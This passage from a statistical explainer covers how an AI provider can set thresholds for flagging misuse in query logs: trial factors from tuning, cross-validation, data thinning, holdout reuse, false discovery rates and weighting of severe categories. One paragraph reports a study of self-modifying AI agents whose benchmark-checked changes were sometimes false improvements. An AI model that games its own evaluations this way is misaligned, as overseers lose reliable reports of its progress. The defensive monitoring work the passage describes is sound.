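The corrections so far assume that the provider settled on its monitor before looking at the log, but in practice people build monitors by looking at logs. They raise a classifier's threshold because it flags too much chemistry homework, merge two categories that keep overlapping, or switch from one-day to three-day windows because the last campaign took three days. Each choice can make a chance burst look more striking, and the count of 1,000 series includes none of these choices.

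### Tuning as a hidden search

Suppose an analyst tries five classifier thresholds with four window lengths, 20 settings in all, and reports the smallest p-value, which is 0.001 after correcting for the number of series searched. If the settings are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value this low without any misuse is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 0.02. The tuning has its own trial factor of 20, which multiplies the one for the series. Real settings overlap, since thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81 flag almost the same conversations, so 20 is an upper limit on the trial factor for tuning.

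The trial factor is less obvious when the analyst ran only one test. Suppose the analyst notices several Spanish-speaking users asking about phishing, defines a category for phishing in Spanish, and gets a p-value of 0.001. If the queries had been about stolen cards in French, the analyst would have defined that category instead. The search space therefore includes every category that some pattern in the log might have suggested, even though the analyst tested only one. Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to suggest a question and to answer it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace complaints about it back to the 1940s.

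Tuning can also make a monitor's false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Suppose a provider compares 20 settings on an old log without misuse and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. If every setting averages ten false alarms a quarter, the lowest of the 20 counts for one quarter will typically be about five. The provider will then plan for about five false alarms a quarter when the average is ten.

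Choices that don't depend on the counts under test add no trials. A provider can set its threshold using labelled conversations from another source, or take its categories from its usage policy, without changing the trial factor.

### Why a trained classifier has no countable trials

Analysts cannot count the settings when software does the tuning. A provider might train a classifier to tell this week's conversations from last month's, then examine those it scores as most typical of this week. This could reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had a category for. But a flexible model will also find differences in pure noise, because some combination of wording, language and length will always be more common this week by chance.

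Training adjusts thousands of numbers together in small steps, so there is no list of settings tried. According to Grosso and colleagues, the effective number of looks depends on how fine a pattern the model can detect. For most models, nobody can set or measure this directly, because it results from the model's design and training. The Gross–Vitells shortcut doesn't help either, since the test scores of trained models generally don't follow the distribution it requires.

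Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, studied how badly this distorts p-values. They began with simulated datasets of 25,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve, with no signal in them. In the simplest version, they divided the central area into 25 squares, picked the square with the highest ratio of observed to expected points, and calculated a p-value for that square alone. The p-values were too small when they used the same points to pick the square and to test it.

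With 25 squares, the trial factor can't exceed 25. A rough calculation gives a value just under 20 for a p-value of 0.001. It is lower because the ratio varies most in the sparse corner squares, so they have the highest ratio disproportionately often.

They then replaced the squares with a neural network, and later with boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small flowcharts. They trained both to distinguish the data from an equally large sample of pure background, then counted the points that scored above a threshold set so that 10% or 1% of the background would pass. Each combination of network weights and threshold acts like one of the 25 squares, but training can reach an unlimited number of combinations.

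They compared three ways of using the data. The third, five-fold cross-validation, divides the data into five parts, trains a model on four and scores the fifth. It repeats this until every part has been scored, then adds up the counts.

| How the data are used | P-values when there is no signal | Ability to pick out a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on everything | much too small | best |
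| Train on one half, test on the other | correct | worst |
| Five-fold cross-validation | somewhat too small | in between |

The last column comes from a second set of tests on simulated proton collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. Each dataset had 120,000 collisions, with four measurements per collision. The p-values that were wrong in the first tests were worse here, probably because noise can form more patterns when there are more measurements. Testing on the training data sometimes gave a p-value of exactly zero, both for the trees and for networks trained to the end, and the researchers could not correct those values.

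Part of the problem is ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data. A standard remedy is early stopping, which ends training once results on separate validation data stop improving. In the tests on the bell curve, early stopping made the neural networks' five-fold p-values correct. It didn't help the trees, because a tree scores each group of points by averaging the training data in that group, so its scores include noise however early training stops.

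Early stopping also made the networks worse at finding real signals. Some detected the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, while early stopping usually kept a version from the first ten. Hein and colleagues conclude that a search may have to accept slightly wrong p-values and correct them afterwards, though a truly independent test set is always safe. They assumed a known background, which a provider never has.

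### Why folds share a large fluctuation

Cross-validation gives wrong p-values here even though no model scores the data it trained on. Suppose the log is split into two folds, A and B, and a category that should have 100 flags happens to have 140. Each fold should have 50 of these flags but has about 70. Training on A therefore selects this category, and testing on B counts about 70 flags. Training on B selects it too, and testing on A counts about 70 more. The total is 140 flags against an expected 100, the same result as choosing and testing the category on the whole log.

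Either test would be valid alone, but adding them as if they were independent is a mistake. When B happens to be high in the category selected using A, the model trained on B will probably select the same category, where A is already known to be high.

Smaller fluctuations cause a smaller error. A category's 115 flags might split into 65 and 50, in which case the two models would probably choose different categories. The error is therefore worst for the smallest p-values, which are the ones a provider would act on.

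Hein and colleagues also tried two and ten folds, and found that the p-values got worse as the number of folds rose. With two folds, the training sets share no data. With five, any two training sets share 75% of their data, and with ten they share 89%, so nearly all the models fit the same fluctuation.

### Four ways to correct for tuning

A provider that has tuned its monitor on a log can choose from four procedures:

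1. Freeze the monitor. Fix the classifier, thresholds, categories and windows on a set date, and test only flags that arrive later.
2. Split the log. Tune on half of the accounts and test on the other half.
3. Cross-fit and calibrate. Divide the accounts into folds, tune on all but one, test on the remaining one, and add up the counts from all the folds. Then run the same procedure on logs without new misuse to learn how far to correct the p-value.
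4. Replay the tuning. Tune and test on the whole log. Then do both again on many logs without new misuse, and compare the real result with the replayed ones.

Freezing the monitor suits providers better than physicists, because a provider gets a new log every day. It also permits any kind of tuning, including tuning based on hunches that nobody wrote down. But the provider can't test the burst that prompted the tuning, only its continuation. A seven-day window also contains tuning data until a week after the freeze, and a news story that influenced the tuning may still be raising the counts. The provider can retune every month as long as it applies each version only to later data.

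Splitting the log gives an answer immediately and permits any kind of tuning, but it weakens the evidence. Suppose a campaign by several accounts produces nine flags in one series of the example log. The test half would contain four or five of them, where the series averages one. Among 1,000 such series, about 19 reach four flags by chance each day, and three or four reach five. In the whole log, at least one of the 1,000 series reaches nine flags by chance on only 21% of days.

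Cross-fitting scores every account and trains on more of the data, so it finds more than a simple split. Its p-values need a fairly small correction, which Hein and colleagues estimated by fitting a curve to simulated results. Grosso and colleagues caution that nobody has established how reliable such corrections are at very small p-values.

Grosso and colleagues call a full replay the "gold standard" when it is feasible. The tuning fits noise in the replayed logs as much as it would in the real logs, so the comparison accounts for every hidden trial. A full replay also uses all the data for both tuning and testing. They consider it the only one of these strategies that gives exact p-values without losing sensitivity.

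Retraining takes most of the computing time, because each replay needs its own training run and a five-sigma result needs about ten million replays. A provider rarely needs that many. With 1,000 replays, it can measure a global p-value of 1% to within about a third of its value. If one training run takes an hour, 50 machines can finish all 1,000 in 20 hours.

A replay also requires tuning that a computer can repeat. An analyst who moves a slider until the chart looks right can't do the same thing on 1,000 logs. If an AI agent did the tuning, the provider could run it again on every log, as long as its instructions were written down.

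Getting logs without misuse is a harder problem. Physicists can simulate collisions from well-tested theory and adjust the results to fit real data, but nobody has a comparable model of what millions of people will ask an AI. A trained classifier may respond more strongly to the differences between simulated and real conversations than to any misuse campaign.

Grosso and colleagues describe two substitutes for a simulator. The first is to shuffle the labels. If the monitor compares this week with the 12 weeks before it, the provider can treat each of the 13 weeks in turn as the current one and retrain the monitor each time. This keeps queries about the same news story together and preserves links between accounts, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 7.7%. Shuffling the weeks separately for each account gives far more combinations but scatters queries about the same story across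 different weeks. Both versions fail if traffic has grown or the classifier has changed, because the weeks are then no longer interchangeable.

The other substitute, the bootstrap, builds each new log by drawing accounts at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. If the real log contains a campaign, so will most of the copies, and the campaign will look normal. A provider could remove accounts it has already banned, but a campaign that nobody has noticed would stay in the log.

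These problems are a reason to limit how much the tuning can do. Grosso and colleagues recommend restricting a model as strongly as the signals of interest allow. For example, a model built from a handful of simple patterns can't fit more regions than it has patterns. A provider could let the tuning choose only from a short list of thresholds and windows, which would leave fewer hidden trials and make each replay quick.

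### Splitting by account

A provider that splits its log into a tuning half and a test half should keep all of an account's queries in the same half. Suppose one persistent user sets off 30 flags with similar wording. If the provider splits by query, about 15 land in each half. The monitor is then tuned to that user's wording, and finding the same wording in the test half appears to be independent confirmation. The same would happen with a crime novelist or a security student, so the result shows only that one person kept asking about one subject.

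Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, took a similar precaution. They built a monitor for an AI model from Reflection AI, training it partly on conversations from real use, and kept related conversations in the same part of the data. They chose thresholds on a validation set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. On a separate test set, the monitor flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, it flagged only 0.56%. With this split, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target on traffic like that in the log, but it was about a tenth as high on a different kind of traffic.

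Splitting by account can't confirm a campaign run from a single account. If the account lands in the tuning half, the provider never tests it. If it lands in the test half, the monitor wasn't tuned on its pattern, although a standard category may still catch it. A campaign run from two accounts has a 50% chance of landing entirely in one half, and a campaign run from five has a 6% chance. For a single account, the provider can freeze the monitor and watch what the account does next, or read its conversations.

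Linked accounts are difficult to split. Two accounts that share a payment method probably belong to the same person and should stay in the same half. A campaign that one person runs through 20 linked accounts then falls entirely into one half, but separating the accounts would count that person as 20 independent users. Keeping them together seems better, since the provider can investigate a linked group in the same way as a single account.

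Splitting the logs doesn't protect against benign surges. A news story raises the counts in both halves, so the test half will correctly show a change.

### Clusters tested on the conversations that formed them

If software forms the clusters, as in Clio, their boundaries come from the log, but ordinary tests assume that somebody defined the groups beforehand. K-means makes the members of each cluster as similar as it can, so its clusters differ from each other even in pure noise.

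Neufeld, Popp and colleagues (2023), in *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, give an example from biology, where researchers sort cells into types by how active their genes are. They simulated 100 identical cells with two genes each and used k-means to form five clusters. They then trained a classifier on some of the cells to predict the clusters of the rest. It was right for 95% of them, although the clusters were pure noise. A provider that checks its clusters by training a classifier to recognise them could be misled in the same way.

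Splitting the conversations in half doesn't help test whether two clusters really differ. After clustering the first half, the analyst has to assign each conversation in the second half to the nearest cluster. The two groups in the second half will then differ because the analyst sorted them by that difference. Neufeld and colleagues note in their review that this still confuses researchers.

A provider usually wants to know whether a cluster is growing, which is easier to test. It can form clusters from last month's log, keep their boundaries fixed, and count new conversations in each as it would for any ordinary category. Alternatively, it can cluster old and new conversations together without using their dates, then shuffle the dates to test whether any cluster has surprisingly many recent conversations. In both cases, the number of clusters counts towards the trial factor.

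Clustering today's conversations alone and comparing the counts with last month's would be a mistake. If a few similar conversations happen to arrive today, k-means may put them in their own cluster, and last month's log will almost always have fewer conversations in that cluster.

Statisticians have also developed tests that account for the clustering by calculating the p-value only among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) gives an exact test of whether the averages of two clusters differ, if the analyst knows how much the data vary. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering to get valid p-values for any rule for merging clusters. These tests require an exact mathematical description of how the clusters formed. Providers that use a language model to summarise conversations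 before clustering them don't have one, so fixed boundaries are more practical for them.

### Dividing each count in two

Data thinning lets the analyst tune and test on the same day of the same series by splitting each count instead of the list of accounts. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for many kinds of data. For a Poisson count, the analyst tosses a coin for each flag to send it to a tuning copy or a test copy, so nine flags might become five and four. Every series appears in both copies with half its usual average. The two copies are independent, so the analyst can tune in any way on one and then test on the other.

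The copies are independent only if the flags follow a Poisson distribution. When flags clump, the coin tosses split each clump between the two copies. In a series with a mean of two flags and a variance of four, the correlation between the copies is one third. If the analyst picks this series because its tuning copy has five flags, the test copy will average 2.3 flags instead of one. The test copy will have five or more flags 11% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the Poisson model.

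A negative binomial version fixes this by splitting each count with a biased coin, whose bias is redrawn at random each time. For this series, every way of dividing a count is equally likely, so nine flags split into nine and zero as often as into five and four. This removes the correlation exactly, but only if the analyst knows the variance. If the analyst assumes a variance of three when it is actually four, a correlation of 0.11 remains.

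Even a good estimate may not be enough. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, tried the negative binomial version on 454 bone marrow cells of one type from one donor. They used one copy of the data to sort the cells into two clusters and the other to test whether 500 genes differed between the clusters. Since the cells were all of one type, about 5% of the tests should have been significant, but all 500 were.

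The failure occurred because genes tend to be active together. Thinning each gene separately makes that gene's two copies independent, but one gene's tuning copy still correlates with another gene's test copy. When Hivert and colleagues clustered and tested each gene alone, the false-positive rate was 5%. Query logs have the same problem because the same users appear in several categories.

The 2026 review found a milder problem in a similar test on 1,000 blood cells of one type. Thinning gave p-values that were still too small, but closer to correct than those from ordinary tests. The choice of method mattered less when the cells really were of two types, where an ordinary test found 800 of 1,000 genes significant and the four corrected methods found between 644 and 714. Likewise, a large campaign would probably show up whatever correction the provider used. For a weaker campaign, dividing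 accounts is safer than dividing counts, because it keeps all of a person's flags together and doesn't depend on an estimate of the variance.

### A held-out log used many times

A held-out log is log data that played no part in building or tuning the monitor. If a provider tests its monitor on that log and adjusts the monitor in response to the result, the log has become part of the tuning and is no longer held out.

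*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that tuning a monitor on k yes-or-no results from the held-out log can raise the chance of an error by a factor of at most 2^k, because the provider could have arrived at no more than 2^k different monitors. Ten results allow for up to 1,024 monitors, so a p-value of 0.00001 becomes roughly 0.01.

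The true number is much smaller when nearly all the answers are "no". Ten tests with at most two passes allow only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 possible sequences of answers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count for AI agents that modify themselves and check each change on a fixed benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only which change passed, if any, and requires a smaller p-value as the number of possible sequences grows.

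In a test of REUSE, a language model proposed improvements to a data classification program over 200 rounds. The test was repeated with 30 random starts. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by the other methods tested were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best.

Dwork and colleagues also propose a "reusable holdout" that hides most of what the held-out data contain. The analyst asks whether a result from the tuning data also holds in the held-out data. If the two results are close, the analyst gets only a confirmation. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. The method can answer a huge number of questions as long as few reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method allows grows only with the square of the amount of held-out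 data, and proposes an alternative that covers more kinds of hypotheses.

Reusing the same data often does less harm in practice than it could in theory. A study of more than 100 data science competitions on Kaggle, summarised in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public rankings. When researchers made new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the new and old images.

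These competitions and benchmarks mostly returned a single score, though. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that the amount of test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions when a test returns results on a few criteria, but can grow much faster, with the square root, when it returns results on enough of them. A monitoring report with separate charts for 40 categories also returns results on many criteria. A provider can reuse a held-out log more times by returning only a pass or a fail, but it should still replace the log regularly because its traffic changes.

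### The trial factor in each case

A frozen monitor needs no extra trial factor for tuning. The provider calculates the global p-value as usual, using only data that had no influence on the monitor.

If the provider chose from a written list of settings, it can multiply the global p-value by the number of combinations on the list. To account for overlap between the settings, it can instead run all of them on each replayed log and keep the best result from each log. If it checked a held-out log while tuning and then tests on that same log, it should multiply the p-value by the number of possible sequences of results it could have seen from those checks.

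When an analyst or a training procedure has shaped the monitor freely, the provider has no ready-made factor by which to multiply the local p-value. It has to replay the tuning to get a global p-value, then divide that by the local p-value to get the trial factor. If it can't replay the tuning, it shouldn't quote a p-value from that log. It can instead treat the burst as a lead, freeze the monitor and use it to test later data.

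For thirteen flags in one series of the example log, the cases compare as follows:

| Monitor | Extra trial factor for tuning | Global p-value, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Best of 20 listed settings | up to 20 | up to 0.004 |
| Adjusted after ten yes-or-no answers from the log under test | up to 1,024 | up to 0.2 |
| Tuned freely on the log | unknown without a replay | unknown without a replay |

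If nobody recorded how the monitor was tuned, the provider should assume that the last row applies.

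## Choosing a threshold that balances false alarms and missed misuse

A provider that has corrected its p-values for searching, repeated looks and tuning still has to decide how small a p-value justifies an investigation. A stricter threshold leads to fewer investigations of chance bursts but misses more of the weaker campaigns. The best threshold depends on how often campaigns happen, how large they are and how serious a mistake would be, none of which a p-value measures.

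### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose that four times a year, somebody runs a one-day campaign that adds eight flags, on average, to one series in the example log. That series then averages ten flags for the day instead of two. The Poisson distribution gives these results for different thresholds:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Campaigns caught | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Extra false alarms per extra campaign caught, compared with the row above |
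|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.08 | 92% | – |
| 12 | 30% | 0.5 | 71% | 1 |
| 11 | 42% | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 10 | 54% | 17 | 11% | 28 |
| 9 | 67% | 87 | 3% | 139 |

With a threshold of nine, investigators would open about 89 cases a year and find fewer than three of the four campaigns. With a threshold of 12, most alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss almost three of the four.

The provider can use the last column to choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 11 catches one more campaign about every two years and adds about six needless reviews for each. Lowering it from 10 to 9 also catches one more campaign about every two years, but adds 139 needless reviews for each. The provider should keep lowering the threshold as long as catching another campaign is worth the extra reviews.

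The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed rate of four campaigns a year. If there were 40 a year, 24% of alarms at a threshold of nine would be real. If there were one every two and a half years, only 20% of alarms at a threshold of 12 would be real. Grosso and colleagues give this dependence as a reason why physicists describe a particle classifier by the fraction of real particles it keeps and the fraction of background it lets through. Those two fractions stay the same when the particle becomes rarer, but the share of selections that are false rises. A provider can estimate the equivalent fractions from test runs on old logs, but it can only guess how many campaigns it has never noticed.

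All of this assumes that flags follow a Poisson distribution. If they clump enough to need the threshold of 23 calculated earlier, the monitor would catch only about one in 600 of these campaigns.

### Matching the window to the campaign

A provider can often detect more misuse without more false alarms by counting flags over a more suitable period. Suppose a campaign lasts a week and adds three flags a day, raising the daily average from two to five. The chance that any of the seven days reaches 12 flags is only about 4%. The average seven-day total, however, rises from 14 to 35, so a seven-day threshold of 35 catches the campaign about half the time. Across the 1,000 series, chance alone produces a seven-day total that high on about 0.6 days a year, roughly as often as it produces a daily count of 12.

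The seven-day count is bad at finding short bursts. A one-day campaign that adds eight flags raises the weekly total to only 22 on average, and the monitor would catch it less than 5% of the time. Running both counts covers both kinds of campaign, with about one false alarm a year in total.

Populations work the same way. A category's total over all 25 populations averages 50 flags a day, and a threshold of 81 gives one false alarm about every two years across the 40 categories. A one-day campaign spread evenly over the populations would have a 50% chance of being detected if it added about 31 flags, or slightly more than one per series. In a single series, ten flags would give the same chance. Spreading out therefore lets a campaign send about three times as many flagged queries before the monitor is likely to catch it.

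### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests, and the Bonferroni correction keeps it below a chosen limit. In a daily scan of the example log, a threshold of ten flags keeps that rate just below 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary and proposed limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, instead. Their procedure, for N tests and a permitted false discovery rate q, is:

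1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/N, the next with 2q/N, the one after that with 3q/N, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value, even if some of those missed their own limits.

They illustrated it with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial compared 15 outcomes, and the four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. At 5%, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and only the first three meet it. The fourth, for a reduction in deaths, passes under the new procedure because the limit for that outcome is four times as high, at 0.013.

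The procedure controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent. Grosso and colleagues note that it also works under a common form of positive dependence, and that a stricter version, which divides the limits by roughly the logarithm of N, works under any dependence. A provider may need the stricter version if the same users and news stories affect several of its series.

In the example log, the advantage of controlling the false discovery rate over using a Bonferroni limit depends on how many series a campaign affects. For a campaign confined to one series, the two methods are practically identical, because that series needs ten flags whether the false discovery rate or the Bonferroni limit is set at 10%. Under the false discovery rate, the threshold falls to nine only if at least three series reach nine on the same day, and to eight only if at least 11 series reach eight. If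 a campaign added eight flags to each of 20 series on the same day, controlling the false discovery rate would catch about 16 of those series, compared with 11 under Bonferroni.

Roeder and Wasserman (2009) explain in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* that when very few of the tested genetic variants affect a disease, controlling the false discovery rate finds little more than Bonferroni does. The gain is larger when real effects are common. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of 50 types of particle collision, ten of which contained a signal. On average, Bonferroni found 3.4 of the ten, and Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, found 4.9. Benjamini–Hochberg raised the chance of at least one false finding from 4% to 22%, but on average only about 4% of its findings were false.

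Applying the procedure every day with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate can still leave most of the year's alarms false. In the example log, about 89% would be. A day without alarms counts as having a false share of zero, and any alarm on a day with no campaign makes that day's false share 100%. If 4.5% of days with no campaign have a false alarm, their rate is 4.5%, within the limit, but the false alarms add up to 17 a year, against about two real ones. Applying the procedure once to the whole year's counts would usually set the threshold at 13 flags, where 92% of alarms are real. That works for an annual review but comes too late to stop a campaign.

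The false discovery rate suits screening, where people use alarms only to choose what to look at next. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of drug development, where chemists want as many candidate compounds as possible, but too many false leads would overburden later tests. Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that broad particle searches follow up an anomaly of three sigma globally by testing it on new data against a much stricter standard. In a daily scan of the example log, three sigma globally corresponds almost exactly to a threshold of 12 flags.

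A decision to ban an account or report someone to the police needs the stricter family-wise standard, because each mistake harms a particular person. A false discovery rate of 10% across 1,000 bans would mean about 100 people wrongly banned. Even an extremely small p-value isn't enough for such a decision, because it can show that a count is unusual but not which accounts were responsible. If a campaign raises a series from two flags to 12, for example, about two of the 12 probably come from ordinary users.

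Outsiders have little evidence of how often these decisions are wrong. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging that figure. It works out to about two referrals a day, but outsiders can't estimate the false discovery rate without knowing how many cases OpenAI reviewed and how many referrals were mistaken.

### Rothman's case against adjusting

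Some epidemiologists think researchers shouldn't correct for multiple comparisons at all. Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, gave the best-known statement of this view in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argues that a correction reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. It also assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. Rothman thinks this assumption undermines empirical science, which expects nature to follow regular laws. He argues that researchers who study real observations rather than random numbers will make fewer mistakes without the correction, and that they shouldn't be so afraid of false leads that they miss important findings. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic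 Data*, likewise call the concern with multiple comparisons unwarranted. They object to doubting a finding because of the context it came from rather than the methods that produced it.

Frane replies that Rothman misdescribes the correction. A single overall test can show only that something is unusual, like a doctor's report that some of a patient's 20 laboratory results are abnormal but not which ones. Bonferroni identifies which tests are significant, and its limit on the chance of a false alarm holds even when some of the effects are real. In the example log, a real phishing campaign doesn't weaken the protection against a false alarm about malware.

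Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, think that whether to correct p-values for multiple comparisons depends on the purpose of the study. They consider it defensible to leave p-values uncorrected when researchers have one focused question and a few closely related tests, and report every test in equal detail. They call this approach "wildly impractical in large-scale searches", where nobody can judge by intuition how many findings are due to chance. They also reject the Bonferroni correction in most settings. They think it makes sense only if real effects are very rare and false positives are so much worse than missed effects that everyone affected would accept detecting only a few percent of the real effects.

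Query logs resemble the large-scale searches that Greenland and Hofman describe. Chance is a good default explanation for nine flags in the example log, since it accounts for 97% of such alarms. Following up a false lead also means reading innocent people's conversations, which Rothman's researchers didn't have to do. But Rothman is right about missed findings. Raising the threshold from nine to 12 cuts the number of campaigns caught by more than half. A provider that chooses 12 only because correcting p-values is conventional has not considered that loss.

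Another dispute concerns which tests to count. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, discuss a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's risk of dying from heart disease. One of eight subgroups gave a p-value of 0.04, which a critic corrected for 24 tests, including 16 from a secondary analysis. Sjölander and Vansteelandt object that researchers could then make any result insignificant by running enough extra tests, even irrelevant ones. They see no principle in ordinary significance testing that determines how many tests to correct for. Greenland and Hofman answer that the context determines the number, but Sjölander and Vansteelandt restate their position in *Authors’ reply to ‘Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs’* (2019). They propose a Bayesian solution,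 in which a second test matters if its result would change how plausible the first effect is. In misuse monitoring, malware flags in one population make a campaign in a neighbouring population more plausible, while a burst of questions about counterfeit money probably doesn't.

### Shrinking estimates to rank the leads

Rather than deciding which bursts pass a threshold, an analyst can adjust all the estimates and investigate the largest first. Steenland, Bray and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Results in Hypothesis-generating or Surveillance Studies*, recommend this when researchers make many similar comparisons and each false lead is expensive to pursue. The method assumes that the observed risks vary more than the true ones, because chance adds to the variation. It therefore moves each estimate towards the average, and moves the uncertain ones furthest:

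adjusted value = (V × estimate + S² × average) / (V + S²)

The values are logarithms of relative risks, V is the variance of the true values, and S² is the variance due to chance in the individual estimate. The analyst estimates V from the spread of all the results.

They tried the adjustment on cancer rates among manual workers in four Nordic countries. For men, 138 of 642 combinations of cancer and occupation had p-values below 0.05, and 95 still did after the adjustment. For women, the number fell from 37 to 13 out of 373. Chimney sweeps' estimated risk of liver cancer fell from 2.2 times the average to 1.1, which suggests that chance explained most of the excess. Plumbers' estimated risk of pleural cancer, a known hazard, fell from 3.2 times the average to 2.0 but remained clearly raised.

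In a query log, nine flags against an expected two and a category total of 225 against an expected 50 both give a ratio of 4.5. If V is 0.05 and the average ratio is one, the adjusted ratios are 1.6 and 4.0, so the analyst would look at the category first. However, the method assumes that the true ratios follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. That assumption fails in a log where nearly all series are ordinary and one contains a large campaign, and the adjustment would shrink the campaign's ratio along with the noise. The method also works poorly for small counts, and Steenland and colleagues left out results based on five or fewer cases. It is more useful for ranking large categories than for deciding whether a small series deserves attention.

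### Giving severe categories more weight

A provider doesn't have to use the same threshold for every category. In the weighted Bonferroni method that Roeder and Wasserman describe, each test gets a weight w, and its p-value has to be below

w × α / N

where α is the permitted family-wise error rate. The weights can take any values from zero upwards, as long as they average one and don't depend on the p-values under test. A test with a weight of ten has a limit ten times as generous, and the other tests pay for it with slightly stricter ones.

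Suppose the provider with the example log accepts one false alarm a year. With equal weights, every series needs 12 flags to raise an alarm. If the provider instead gives a weight of 18 to the 25 series in its most severe category and 0.56 to the other 975, the severe series need only ten flags, and the monitor catches 54% of the one-day campaigns in them instead of 30%. The other series still need 12, because flags come in whole numbers and the original threshold used only half of the permitted false alarms.

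That unused allowance makes the result unusually favourable, but Roeder and Wasserman found a similar pattern in general. Placing a few large weights on the right tests greatly increases the chance of detection, while placing them on the wrong ones reduces it only slightly. Lin and Lee (2012), in *Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control*, also consider weights promising when real effects are rare.

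*Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies* distinguishes weights based on outside knowledge from weights estimated from the data. Geneticists can use earlier studies of families, for example, to decide which parts of the genome to favour. A provider could set its weights using past investigations or warnings from other companies. If it estimated them from the log it was testing, that would be a form of tuning, and it would need to correct for it.

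### Prior odds and the Occam factor

Bayes's theorem gives another way to set the weights, and shows how the probability of a campaign differs from its severity:

odds of a campaign after the count = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the count during a campaign divided by its probability on a normal day. For a campaign that raises the average from two flags to ten, the ratio for k flags is e^(−8) × 5^k.

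Four campaigns a year in 1,000 series make the odds of a campaign in any one series on any one day about one to 91,000. Nine flags have a likelihood ratio of 655, which raises the odds to one to 139, or a probability below 1%. Exactly 12 flags give a ratio of about 82,000 and a probability of 47%. (The 71% in the first table is higher because it includes days with 13 flags or more.)

This calculation contains no trial factor because the low prior odds already account for the search. If the analyst knows only that there may be one campaign somewhere in the log today, each of the 1,000 series gets a thousandth of the prior probability. Nine flags in one series then contribute 655/1,000, or 0.66, to the overall likelihood ratio, which is no evidence for a campaign. Bayesians call this penalty the Occam factor, and here it is close to the trial factor of 890. Grosso and colleagues explain that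 both depend on how many possible signals can be distinguished using the data. The Bayesian method accounts for the search at the start by spreading the prior probability, while the usual correction does so at the end. Weighted e-values, described earlier, also spread the evidence in advance.

If half of all past campaigns were in one category of 25 series, its starting odds would be about one to 4,600. Ten flags there would then mean a 42% probability of a real campaign, almost as high as the probability with 12 flags when campaigns are equally likely everywhere.

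The threshold for review should depend on how severe the misuse would be, even though severity doesn't change these probabilities. If missing a campaign is C times as bad as a needless review, a review is worthwhile when the odds of a campaign are better than one to C. With the original starting odds and C equal to 1,000, eight flags are enough to justify a review. In one category of 25 series, that threshold would cause about ten false alarms a year, which a provider might well accept for malware aimed at hospitals but not for spam.

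### One credible query about mass-casualty weapons

For the most severe harms, the provider shouldn't wait for a cluster before reviewing queries. Suppose it receives one query a month about making a weapon that could kill thousands of people, and a trained reader would take each of these queries seriously. Even if only one in 1,000 comes from somebody with real intent, reviewing them all is worthwhile if missing that person is more than 1,000 times as bad as a needless review. That is hard to dispute, and the provider would have only 12 queries a year to read.

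A count would help little here anyway, because somebody planning an attack alone may send one revealing query and never produce a burst. The evidence is in the wording of the query and the rest of the conversation, and it doesn't become weaker because the provider also monitors 999 other series. A trial factor corrects for having searched for an unusual count, so it doesn't apply to a request that is alarming in itself.

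Nordin and colleagues also note that an alert doctor may recognise the first anthrax patient before the surveillance system raises an alarm, though the system's data would still help show how far the attack had spread. A provider could likewise use its counts to look for related queries after a reviewer has found a worrying one.

### Simulated anthrax releases

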